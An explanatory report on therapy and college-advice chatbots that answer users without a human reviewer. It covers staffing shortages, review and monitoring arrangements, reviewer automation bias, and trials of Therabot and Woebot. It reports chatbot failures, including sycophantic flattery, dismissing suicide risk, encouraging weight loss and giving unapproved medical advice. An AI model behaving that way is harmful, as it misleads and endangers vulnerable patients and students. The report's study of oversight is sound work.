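# AI Therapists and College Advisors That Answer Patients and Students Directly, Without a Human Reviewer

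## What it means for a chatbot to answer patients and students directly

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation, usually in writing. Many of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a program that composes text by predicting the next words. Patients now ask these chatbots for help with depression, anxiety or a crisis, and students ask them where to apply to college, how to apply and how to pay for it. People used to bring these problems to a trained professional. A service's *beneficiary* is the patient or student it exists to help.

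In *direct deployment*, the model's reply reaches the patient or student without a human approving it first. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (Paulus, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reported the views of a study group of mental health researchers, who saw safety as the deciding issue for patient-facing chatbots because these "operate outside clinician supervision, at scale, and in emotionally charged contexts". The open question is what a human reviewer would add to such a service, and whether something cheaper could do the same.

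### The shortage of therapists and counselors

Services answer people directly mainly because there are too few professionals. According to *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), a US government report by the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, 137 million people, or 40% of the population, lived in an area with an official shortage of mental health professionals on December 2, 2025. The average wait for behavioral health services was 48 days. If present patterns continue, the center expects the supply of psychologists to meet 48% of demand in 2038, and the supply of mental health counselors to meet 55%.

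Staff shortages are only one reason people go untreated. About 62 million American adults had a mental illness in 2024, and 48% of them got no treatment. Of those 29.5 million untreated adults, only 6.1 million felt they needed treatment. Among adults who felt an unmet need, 65% named cost as a main reason. A free chatbot avoids both the cost and the wait, which helps explain its appeal even where there are plenty of therapists.

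The figures for school counselors are more mixed. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA) recommends one counselor for every 250 students. ASCA (2026) put the national average for 2024–25 at 371 students per counselor, the lowest since it began counting in 1986. (The chart in ASCA's *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025* has 372, with states ranging from 172 in Vermont to 570 in Arizona.) High school counselors have far fewer students than the average. In the 35 states that count them separately, each has between 195 and 224, which meets the recommendation for the first time.

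A college applicant at a typical high school has a counselor but gets little of the counselor's time. In the survey behind ASCA's *State of the Profession 2025* (2026), high school counselors spent 19% of their time on appraisal and advisement. For a counselor with 210 students and a forty-hour week, that comes to about two minutes per student per week, and not all of it concerns college. NACAC, the association of college admission counselors, found that counseling departments in public schools spend 22% of their time on college admission, compared with 51% in private schools. Almost a quarter of US schools had no counselor in 2021–22, according to federal data in LAist's *AI chatbots can cushion the high school counselor shortage*.

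According to NACAC, high school seniors who had talked one-on-one with a counselor were 6.8 times more likely to complete the FAFSA, the federal application for student financial aid, and 3.2 times more likely to attend college. But students who already plan on college are also the ones who see a counselor, so we can't tell from these figures how much the conversations helped.

School counselors face both shortages. In ASCA's survey, 40% said they had serious difficulty finding mental health services to refer students to.

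### How a chatbot produces its reply

Older chatbots worked from a script. The earliest, ELIZA, was created in 1966, and for decades its successors ran on "if–then" rules, which sent a set reply when a message contained certain words, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. Woebot, a therapy chatbot from 2017, used a more modern version of this method. Its maker, Woebot Health, said that when it used a language model, it was most often to sort the user's message into one of a fixed set of categories. The software then sent text that a human had written for that category. College chatbots began the same way. Jon Siapno, a counselor who started building one for a California charter school during the pandemic, told LAist that he had expected to spend two years writing the questions and answers.

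The great advantage of a scripted chatbot is that a person has read every sentence before any patient does. But nobody has checked whether each sentence suits the message it answers, and prewritten sentences often fit poorly. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* describes rule-based chatbots as offering tight control over content but poor understanding and little flexibility.

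A generative chatbot writes a new reply each time. *Using large language models in psychology* (Demszky, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers train the underlying model. They hide some of the words in a very large body of text and have the model predict them. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions are closer. Further training on examples of instructions and on human feedback makes the replies more coherent and relevant.

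To answer a message, the model takes the conversation so far as its input, calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The patient's words are part of the input, so the reply can refer to her exam, her brother and her bad week of sleep. The model usually picks words with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers. Nobody can approve a generative chatbot's sentences in advance, as Woebot's writers did with theirs, because the model produces them only after the patient or student sends a message.

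A model can learn to continue text plausibly without learning to give good advice. In March 2023 Demszky and colleagues asked GPT-3, now a very old model, to write a conversation between an anxious college applicant and an advisor. The advisor suggested a timeline, some online courses and a bit of self-care, all of which sounded sensible. The researchers called the output "on-topic, grammatically correct useless information". A large randomized experiment had already found that guidance of this kind made no difference to whether students stayed in college.

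Later models are far better, but the example illustrates two ways of judging any chatbot. *Expert evaluation* means judging a reply by what professionals think of it, and *impact evaluation* by its measured effect on the people who receive it. Many counselors would have approved GPT-3's advice, since many give the same advice themselves. Experts also have to guess how someone else will take a message, and Demszky and colleagues point out that people with low self-esteem often feel worse after a compliment. For therapy, impact evaluation usually means a randomized trial, often with a *waitlist control*, a comparison group that receives the treatment only after the trial ends.

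Training on human approval can also lead to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. This is bad when a student is sure that one famous college will admit her, and worse when a therapy patient is sure that he is worthless.

Still, the market has moved toward generated replies. The Woebot app shut down in 2025, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* links the closure to both this shift and uncertainty about regulation.

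### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

A *purpose-built chatbot* is one designed and offered for therapy or college advice. One example is Ivy, a free AI college counselor that CollegeVine released in 2023 and that millions of students have used. A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is one that people use for therapy or college advice as well as for other tasks, such as finding recipes and writing code.

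A specialized chatbot can run on much the same model as a general one. Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) explained in *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* that developers typically make a specialized model by further training a general one on selected material from the field. Sometimes it is enough to show the model a few good examples. In an experiment that Demszky and colleagues recount, researchers showed language models five speeches in which expert math teachers encouraged their students to believe that ability can grow, and the models then wrote their own. About a thousand adolescents rated the models' speeches and the teachers', and the ratings did not differ significantly.

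Much of what a purpose-built service can add is outside the model itself, such as topic limits, alarms, and perhaps some staff. Coach, a career advisor from the nonprofit CareerVillage, declines long conversations about subjects other than careers, its director told LAist. A student who types her question into ChatGPT gets only the limits its maker chose for all users.

This report covers both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots, because people already use general-purpose ones for mental health support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarizes surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of language model users had used one for their mental health.

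### Two messages under four arrangements

Suppose that at eleven on a Sunday night a patient writes to a chatbot, "I don't see the point of carrying on with any of this." At the same hour, a high school senior asks whether she can skip the FAFSA because her parents earn too much. The model gets both wrong. It tells the patient that Sundays are hard for everyone and suggests an early night. It tells the student to skip the form, although the form has no income limit and many colleges use it to award their own money. If the chatbot answers directly, the patient and the student receive these replies immediately. A human reviewer could catch the mistakes before the replies were sent, but the patient and the student would have to wait for the review, and the length of that wait would depend on the service's staffing.

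Under *pre-send review*, a human reads, edits or rejects each drafted reply before it is sent. The model finishes both drafts in seconds, and then they sit in a queue. The patient may wait a few minutes if a therapist is on shift, or all night if the office doesn't open until Monday morning. Demszky and colleagues list therapists editing drafted replies to patients in distress as a possible use of language models, and they favor keeping human experts in charge of exchanges with vulnerable people. But the check depends on the reviewer, who may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. A tired counselor with sixty drafts to clear may approve the FAFSA answer because it reads smoothly.

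Under *after-the-fact monitoring*, a human reads some or all conversations after the replies have been delivered. Both people get their answers within seconds. On Monday a staff member opens the logs. If she reads these two conversations, she can phone the patient, write to the student and get the developers to fix the fault, but she cannot take back what the patient read on Sunday night. Some of this reading is informal. LAist quotes a founder of CollegeVine describing students in Ivy's chat logs who told the chatbot it was like their best friend. Paulus and colleagues want more systematic monitoring, modeled on how drug regulators track side effects, with records of harms, near misses and failed alerts.

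*Escalation* means handing a conversation to a human, usually after an automatic alert. Software scans the patient's message for signs of danger, and if it finds any, a crisis worker joins, perhaps within minutes. The worker can stop the rest of the conversation from going wrong, though the first bad reply may already be on the screen. But the worker joins only if the software raises an alert, and the patient in this example never mentioned suicide. Paulus and colleagues warn that models may respond properly to an explicit statement of suicidal intent and still miss hopelessness, growing isolation or a sense of being a burden. The student's question contains no sign of danger, so a crisis alert will not go off, and she will skip the form.

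*Sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous cases that a detector or reviewer catches. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be truly dangerous cases. A detector can have high sensitivity and still have a low positive predictive value. If 20 of 10,000 conversations are dangerous, a detector with 90% sensitivity catches 18 of them and misses two. If it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations by mistake, it raises about 100 false alarms. Its positive predictive value is then 18 out of 118, or about 15%, and someone has to read all 118 flagged conversations.

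In the last arrangement, the chatbot answers patients and students without a human reviewer. Woebot ran this way at its launch. Its founder, Alison Darcy, said in MobiHealthNews' *Woebot Labs debuts fully AI mental health chatbot via Facebook Messenger* that the company saw no conversations and received no alerts, although the software could still point users who seemed at risk to a suicide hotline. Patients and students get an answer immediately, at any hour. Only the software can stop a bad reply from being sent. After that, only a patient or student who doubts the reply, or a friend or parent who happens to hear about it, can catch the mistake.

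Of the four arrangements, only pre-send review is not direct deployment. A service can combine these arrangements, for example by using alerts at night and having staff read a sample of conversations in the morning.

### Harm within minutes and harm after months

A bad therapy reply can cause harm almost immediately, because a patient in distress may act on it before anyone can intervene. Lawrence and colleagues collected reports of chatbots that dismissed suicide risk or encouraged drug use, dieting and weight loss. Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, also encouraged weight loss. Lawrence and colleagues rated the risk of leaving humans out as lower when a model teaches people about mental health, medium when it assesses them and higher when it treats them.

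College advice looks more like teaching because it deals with forms, dates and prices, and the harm it does is hard to notice. A student who skips the FAFSA after a chat in the autumn feels fine at the time. In April a college admits her with no aid, and she may never connect the bill with that chat. A poor choice of college can take years to show, and even then nobody knows how she would have done at the other college.

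Someone who reviews a therapy chatbot's logs has to read them quickly, while someone who reviews a college advisor's logs can take longer but has to know the facts. A reviewer who reads the logs a few days later may be too late to help a patient, but can still correct bad advice to a student if the deadline hasn't passed. A reviewer might notice a patient's distress without special knowledge, but a wrong answer about financial aid can sound polite and confident, so only someone who knows the rules will see the mistake.

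The two roles sometimes overlap. Therapy can also go wrong slowly, and Paulus and colleagues worry about patients who come to rely on a chatbot over many weeks and stop seeking other help. College applicants, in turn, bring up their fears when they talk about applications. In one of the messages Demszky and colleagues gave to GPT-3, a college applicant asked, "What if I'm not good enough for college?" A college chatbot will get messages like this too, sometimes from a student who is in real trouble.

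## What is gained and lost when no human checks the message

The most obvious gain from direct deployment is speed. According to the 2025 review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, supporters of therapy chatbots point out that the software needs no human in real time. It can therefore answer people who would otherwise wait or get no care, and professionals can spend more time on severe cases.

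Speed also matters for tailoring, because a chatbot tailors its advice mostly through back-and-forth. For example, a patient writes that she can't do the breathing exercise because she shares a room with her sister, and the chatbot suggests something else. If a reviewer takes an hour over each turn, ten turns take ten hours, and most people will have given up by then. Delay matters less for a single reply, since a draft that a therapist approves on Monday can fit the patient's message just as well as one that arrives on Sunday night.

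Some patients write to a chatbot because no person will read what they write. *It Listens Better Than My Therapist* (2025) notes that people may find sensitive subjects easier to raise with an AI because they don't fear its judgment. Spencer and Masboungi (2025), in *Enabling access or automating empathy?*, examined chatbots for women and girls in wars and humanitarian crises and cite research suggesting that shame makes people more willing to confide in a chatbot. Human review reduces that willingness, even if it happens a week later. A patient who knows about the reviewer may leave out what she is ashamed of, and then even a carefully reviewed reply addresses the wrong problem. Still, a chatbot without a reviewer isn't necessarily private. Spencer and Masboungi found that Woebot's terms allowed the company to use what people wrote to improve its services.

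The largest gain is help for people who would otherwise get none. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases of mental illness in high-income countries had received no treatment in the previous year. Even among people in those countries who are treated for major depression, only 23% get care that meets minimum standards.

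When an AI answers patients or students directly, no reviewer can stop a harmful reply. How much protection a reviewer would add depends on how often the model writes harmful replies and how many of them the reviewer would notice.

### A simple model of review

Suppose a service sends N replies a week. Each draft has a chance p of being harmful, and reviewers catch a share c of the harmful drafts. Then:

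Harmful replies delivered = N × p × (1 − c)

In an invented example, a service sends 1,000,000 replies a week and 1 draft in 10,000 is harmful, so the model writes 100 harmful drafts a week. Without review, all 100 reach patients or students. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 20 get through. At 30 seconds a reply, reading all the drafts takes about 8,333 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 208 people. The reviewers spend about 104 hours reading for each of the 80 harmful replies they stop.

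A filter greatly reduces the reviewers' work. Software scores each draft, holds back the 1% that look most dangerous and sends the rest immediately. Suppose the 10,000 drafts it holds back include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. About two reviewers can read 10,000 drafts in a week. If they still catch 80% of the harmful drafts they read, they stop 72. The filter misses 10 and the reviewers miss 18, so 28 still arrive. If s is the filter's sensitivity, the formula becomes N × p × (1 − s × c).

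| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Full-time reviewers | Harmful replies delivered per week |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 |
| Every draft, 30 seconds each, c = 0.8 | 208 | 20 |
| Flagged drafts only, 30 seconds each, c = 0.8 | 2 | 28 |
| Flagged drafts only, 5 minutes each, c = 0.95 | 21 | about 15 |

The last row shows how a service could use the time it saves. If five minutes of reading raised the reviewers' catch rate to 95%, 21 careful reviewers would do better than 208 hurried ones. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who edited AI-written answers to patients, similarly proposes matching the level of review to the stakes of the advice, because doctors can't feasibly read every answer when patients ask many questions.

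This result may not hold if reviewers stop paying attention, which they may do because only 0.9% of the drafts the filter sends them are harmful. It also depends on the filter recognizing harm. Unless the software checks facts against the official rules, a college service's filter could miss most of the mistakes that matter, such as advice to skip the FAFSA.

### Why reviewers miss harmful drafts

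Reviewers may catch fewer than 80% of harmful replies because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If the 208 reviewers did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, 80 of the 100 harmful replies would reach patients.

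Reading a mammogram is quite different from reading a message, and the experiment's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than the drafts in the example. But the rarity of bad drafts probably makes the reviewer's job harder. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes a well-documented finding that people watching for signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer. Each of the 208 reviewers reads about 4,800 drafts a week and encounters a harmful one about once every two weeks.

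People also become less careful soon after seeing a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. But participants who missed a defect often remained very confident, so a service could not rely on its reviewers' own sense of how well they were doing.

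So p and c are not independent. If the developer improves the model until only 1 draft in 100,000 is harmful, each reviewer sees a harmful draft about once every five months, and by then may be approving everything. Fewer harmful replies reach patients and students, but mostly because the model has improved.

However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomized trial, compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes from doctors who didn't, and found no sign that doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's content. Those doctors were seeing the patients themselves, while a reviewer may have only the text. Still, clinicians do seem to notice some errors in text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the AI-drafted messages they chose to use had 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69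 for drafts overall.

College advice is easier for a reviewer to check than therapy. She can look up the rule behind the FAFSA answer, but she can't look up whether "Sundays are hard for everyone" is the right thing to tell this patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Checking either kind of draft may take longer than 30 seconds. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilot programs in which clinicians nearly always had to edit the AI's drafts. If each draft took two minutes, the example would require 833 reviewers.

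### Slow harm, repeated mistakes and delay

The formula counts harmful replies, but some harm doesn't come from any single reply. Suppose a patient asks the chatbot every night whether her friends hate her, and it kindly reassures her each time. After three months she can't sleep without asking, even though a reviewer would have approved every message. The catch rate for this kind of harm is close to zero, however good the reviewers are, unless someone reads the whole conversation. Monitoring after the fact works better here than review before sending, because staff can spend an hour on the full record without keeping the patient waiting.

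Long use is common enough for its risks to matter. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert views, describes a study of adolescents in which 17% showed signs of relying on AI companions at the start and 24% did at follow-up. Companion apps aren't therapy, but a lonely patient could easily use a therapy chatbot in the same way. Small risks also add up over a long treatment. If a patient receives 1,000 replies, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 9.5%.

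A chatbot that misunderstands a financial aid rule misleads everyone who asks about it, whereas a counselor with the same misunderstanding misleads only her own students. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* makes this point about therapy chatbots, which are meant to serve large numbers of people. It says human therapists make mistakes but "aren't risky at scale".

A repeated mistake is at least easier to find. If a fault affects 1 reply in 200, a worker who reads 1,000 random replies has a better than 99% chance of coming across it, and at 30 seconds each the reading takes about a day. The same sample has less than a 10% chance of including a 1 in 10,000 mistake. So random checks after delivery can replace much of a reviewer's work in catching common faults, provided the worker recognizes them, but they do little to catch rare ones.

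The formula also leaves out the harm done by waiting. In the example, the reviewers stop 80 harmful replies a week and delay a million, or one stopped for every 12,500 delayed. If more than 1 delay in 12,500 does as much harm as a harmful reply, reviewing every draft does more harm than good. Silence can itself be harmful, as one test illustrates. An author posed as a survivor of violence and told a chatbot about the abuse, and the chatbot repeatedly answered that its servers seemed to be down. Spencer and Masboungi, who ran the test, warn that bad responses to such disclosures can make survivors less likely to report violence later.

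Waiting a few hours for a reviewer could be very dangerous for a patient in crisis, but it usually does no harm to a student asking about the FAFSA, except on the night before a deadline. Judged on delay alone, pre-send review suits college advice better than therapy, even though the case for having a reviewer seems strongest in therapy.

### What a reviewer can't know about the reader

In 2023 Demszky and colleagues proposed an approach called "AI-in-the-loop, humans in charge". An expert, such as a teacher, controls the conversation and accepts or rejects the model's suggestions, so the model doesn't talk directly to vulnerable people such as struggling students. They meant this mainly to protect against bias, since models learn stereotypes from their training text and an expert can reject a reply that repeats one. They also wanted the people a tool is meant to serve to help design and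 test it. For a college advice tool, that would include underserved students.

The same paper gives a good reason to doubt the expert. Nobody can fully know how another person understands a situation, which Demszky and colleagues call the "intersubjectivity problem". When asked to reassure a college applicant, GPT-3 wrote that she had all the skills to succeed and "I believe in you". An applicant who is afraid of disappointing her parents might feel this as more pressure to succeed, but most reviewers would find it kind, and they may know nothing about her parents. According to Demszky and colleagues, people are worse at guessing how someone else sees a situation when the two differ in race, gender or politics, and people with more power are generally less attuned to how those with less power see things.

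A person who reviews messages before they are sent does much the same job as an expert evaluator, only faster, and faces the same problem. She can catch harm that is visible in the text, such as a false statement about the FAFSA or a tip for losing weight. Harm that depends on how the patient hears the words is much harder to catch, and a stranger working through a queue will miss more of it than the patient's own therapist would.

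The gap is widest for patients who understand language in unusual ways. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that language models produce replies suited to typical readers, while psychiatric patients are more likely to read them atypically. They give the example "Do everyone a favour, please", which most people would take as a request for help but someone else could take as an instruction to kill himself. So p is an average, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 across all patients could hide a much higher rate among people with paranoia. A reviewer who doesn't know which patients those are will read the draft as a typical person would.

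David Yeager, a psychologist and one of Demszky's coauthors, says in Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren't Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard* that clinical psychologists frequently disagree on what to advise and often misjudge what will help a patient. Demszky and colleagues therefore recommend using two kinds of evaluation where possible, first having experts check that a text contains what it should and then running an impact evaluation.

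Their math experiment shows why the second step matters. Without examples from expert teachers, a language model wrote a cheerful speech telling students that algebra was challenging but fun and that hard work would pay off. A reviewer could easily have approved it. The adolescents rated it poorly at encouraging the belief that ability can grow, because it ignored their fear that struggling meant they were bad at math.

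Impact evaluation can't entirely replace a reviewer, though. If a message has no effect, researchers may not know whether the text expressed the idea badly or the idea itself doesn't work. A trial can show whether the chatbot usually helps, which a reviewer can't learn from reading drafts, but it is too small to measure rare harm. At the invented rate of 1 harmful draft in 10,000, a trial in which 100 patients each received 100 replies would produce about one harmful reply.

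### The therapeutic alliance

Some critics think a chatbot can't be a therapist even if all its replies are good. Therapists call their working relationship with a patient the *therapeutic alliance*. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten guidelines and manuals for mental health professionals, and nine of them stressed the importance of this alliance.

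Moore and colleagues argue that the results of therapy depend on the relationship between therapist and patient, and that this relationship has to be between people. In their view, empathy requires experiencing what someone else is going through and caring about it. A language model has no identity and nothing at stake, so it can't take part in such a relationship. People find chatbots easier to talk to because no one is listening, but Moore and colleagues see this as part of the problem because the patient never practices being open with another person. In their experiments, models often responded badly to signs of delusion or suicidal thinking. Better models might fix those failures, but by this argument they still couldn't form the relationship that therapy requires.

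In the American Academy's collection, the sociologist Sherry Turkle writes that a program's conversations with a patient are "not one-on-one but one-on-none", because a program that has never feared illness or loved anyone can only perform empathy.

Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot and so has an interest in the question, disagrees in the same collection. Researchers already measure the alliance with a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers the tasks and goals of treatment and the bond between the two parties. Chatbot users can fill it in too. Darcy sees the relationship as a way to get patients to do the difficult exercises that make them better, which they are more willing to do when they feel understood. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* is also optimistic, partly because a chatbot is always available.

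The questionnaire can't settle this disagreement. A high score shows that the patient feels cared for, and Turkle accepts that people report good feelings after talking to machines. She objects that nobody on the other end cares about them. Whether that matters depends on what therapy is for. If the aim is to reduce symptoms, trials can test whether patients need a human for that. Turkle thinks the aim is to develop an inner capacity for relationships, which a questionnaire about this week's mood will not measure.

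Pre-send review does very little to answer the alliance objection. A human reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a draft and never meets the patient has no relationship with them. Unless the reviewer is the patient's own therapist, the objection applies almost as much to a reviewed chatbot as to an unreviewed one, which makes it an argument against chatbot therapists in general.

One point from Moore and colleagues does support having a human nearby. Therapists also act outside the conversation. They can help arrange medication, housing or a hospital stay, and in the United States they have a duty to warn or protect people whom a patient credibly threatens. It isn't clear what a chatbot should do about such a threat, but a staff member who reads the conversation can at least call someone.

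The objection has little force for most college advice, because a student can get the right answer about the FAFSA from a website that doesn't care about her. It has more force when she asks whether she is good enough for college.

### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

The usual reply to these worries is that many people have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. Spencer and Masboungi quote an academic who says that for these people the choice is "chatbot versus nothing". This is also an argument against compulsory review, because a free service probably can't pay 208 reviewers and may close if it has to. Closing would prevent 100 harmful replies a week, but it would also end the other 999,900.

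Holly Dubois makes a milder version of the argument in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection. She wants trained humans in the loop, but less often than people tend to assume, and she warns that limiting access could hold back care for people with serious mental illness. She notes that more than half of US counties have no access to a psychiatrist.

But a chatbot is better than nothing only if its replies help. If the other 999,900 replies are as useless as GPT-3's college advice, the service does harm for no benefit. Moore and colleagues want precautionary restrictions because they think the danger outweighs the need for access. But restrictions can also leave people with depression untreated, which is dangerous too. The dispute is hard to resolve without knowing how much good the harmless replies do.

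Comparing these systems with "nothing" is also often wrong, because a person in distress may have a friend, a hotline, a self-help book or an appointment in six weeks. *Waiting for a digital therapist* notes that Woebot's website advertised "no such thing as appointments or waiting rooms here". That invites comparison with a visit to a therapist, so the company can't reasonably ask critics to compare its product with nothing. In college advice, a wrong answer may be worse than no answer, because a student who hears nothing on Sunday night may ask her counselor on Monday or fill in the form anyway.

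Spencer and Masboungi doubt that chatbots reach the people with the least help, because users need a phone, electricity and the ability to read, and in some homes an abusive relative monitors the phone. Chatbots can also be expensive to develop. One British firm told them that testing a model could cost $170,000 for the first six weeks, money that might otherwise pay for local caseworkers. These concerns apply most in war zones and less to an American teenager with her own phone. Spencer and Masboungi also cite AI tools from a company called Limbic, including a chatbot, that reportedly increased referrals to specialized mental health care in the UK by 15%, and by much more among nonbinary people. But the Limbic chatbot helped people reach human care, so its success is weak evidence for a chatbot that works alone.

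Using AI because human help is scarce could also make that help scarcer over time. In 2019, *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* accepted that AI could be "decidedly better than no services at all" where care is scarce, but warned that institutions might use it to justify replacing existing services. Turkle's colleagues tell her that "there are no people for these jobs", and she answers that the money going into AI could train people to do them. Her answer assumes the money would be redirected, and investors who fund chatbots may not want to fund clinics. Still, a school district that already has a chatbot could find it easier to leave a counseling job unfilled.

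Whether a chatbot is better than nothing may depend on the chatbot. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) accepts that many people can't get formal care, but argues that findings about purpose-built chatbots don't extend to general-purpose ones, which weren't designed or clinically validated for mental health.

The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, writing in the American Academy's collection, would judge each task separately. He compares a chatbot that gives general sleep advice at midnight to an interactive pamphlet, which nobody expects a clinician to approve again for each reader. Diagnosing someone with a serious mental illness would almost certainly need heavy human supervision. Arthur Kleinman, also a psychiatrist, would restrict the use of AI for people with psychotic disorders and for anyone who might be at risk of suicide. But a service can't always tell who these people are, since someone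 who asks for sleep advice at midnight may be awake because he is thinking about suicide.

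## Randomized trials of therapy chatbots

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether a chatbot's ordinary replies help people. Researchers choose at random who gets the chatbot, so that the groups are otherwise alike, and compare the groups some weeks later. They usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They often report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

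### Therabot

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began building in 2019. They trained it on conversations they had written in the style of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. For their trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to get Therabot immediately and 104 to an eight-week waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

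*Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a Medscape news report, gives the average change in symptom scores:

| Symptoms | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waitlist, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waitlist, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorders | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

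The three questionnaires use different scales, so a bigger number in one row doesn't mean a bigger benefit. All differences between the groups were statistically significant. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists effect sizes of about 0.85 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating concerns, all large.

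Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, reported that depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages include improvement that would have happened without Therabot. After eight weeks, the waitlist group's depression score had fallen by more than half as much as the Therabot group's. The difference between the two declines, 3.71 points, was Therabot's own contribution.

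About 95% of the people who got Therabot used it. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it, often at bad moments such as the middle of the night. They rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on the five-point Working Alliance Inventory, similar to outpatients' ratings of their alliance with human therapists.

Therabot's replies went straight to participants, but the trial team monitored them unusually closely. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that clinicians and researchers read the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. Software also scanned the conversation for signs of a crisis. If it found any, a flashing button offered to connect the participant to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted to assess the danger. The chatbot kept responding in the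 meantime, even to people who ignored both the button and the call. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, thought that cutting them off could do more harm. According to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*, he personally monitored all the messages.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. If Therabot sent one reply per message, it sent about 26,000 replies, so staff corrected roughly 1 in 2,000, or about one for every eight participants. The per-reply rate is five times the invented rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier for harmful drafts, though not all medical advice is harmful. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a different chatbot, mentions that Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events.

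A trial with staff standing by doesn't test an unsupervised product. When participants wrote about suicide, a clinician contacted them. Without the care team, they would have had only the chatbot and the button, and nobody knows how those conversations would have ended. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who wasn't involved, told Medscape that people might conclude from the trial that "we can just turn patients over to chatbots", but "that is not what happened". Michael Heinz, who led the trial, agrees that no generative chatbot is ready to work entirely on its own in mental health.

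The benefits probably depend less on the staff. If the 28 interventions reached 28 different people, or about a quarter of the Therabot group, each would have had to lower a participant's depression score by about 13 points to explain the whole 3.5-point advantage at four weeks. A phone call or a corrected message seems unlikely to do that much. So an unsupervised Therabot would probably have helped the average user about as much, unless people trusted it mainly because clinicians were behind it. We can learn much less from the trial about what it would have done to the few people in danger.

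### Woebot with and without generated replies

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Woebot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. A language model wrote some of the replies in the version that 81 adults used, and the other 79 used the ordinary scripted version. Participants joined in October 2023 and took part for two weeks each. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health.

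In this trial, software did much of the work that people did in the Therabot trial. If a message seemed to express an intention to hurt oneself or others, one program kept it from the language model and sent the user a list of helplines. A second program caught off-topic messages. The model had instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, and other software checked each reply before the user saw it. After the trial, two team members read all 2,207 generated replies and found that none had broken the rules.

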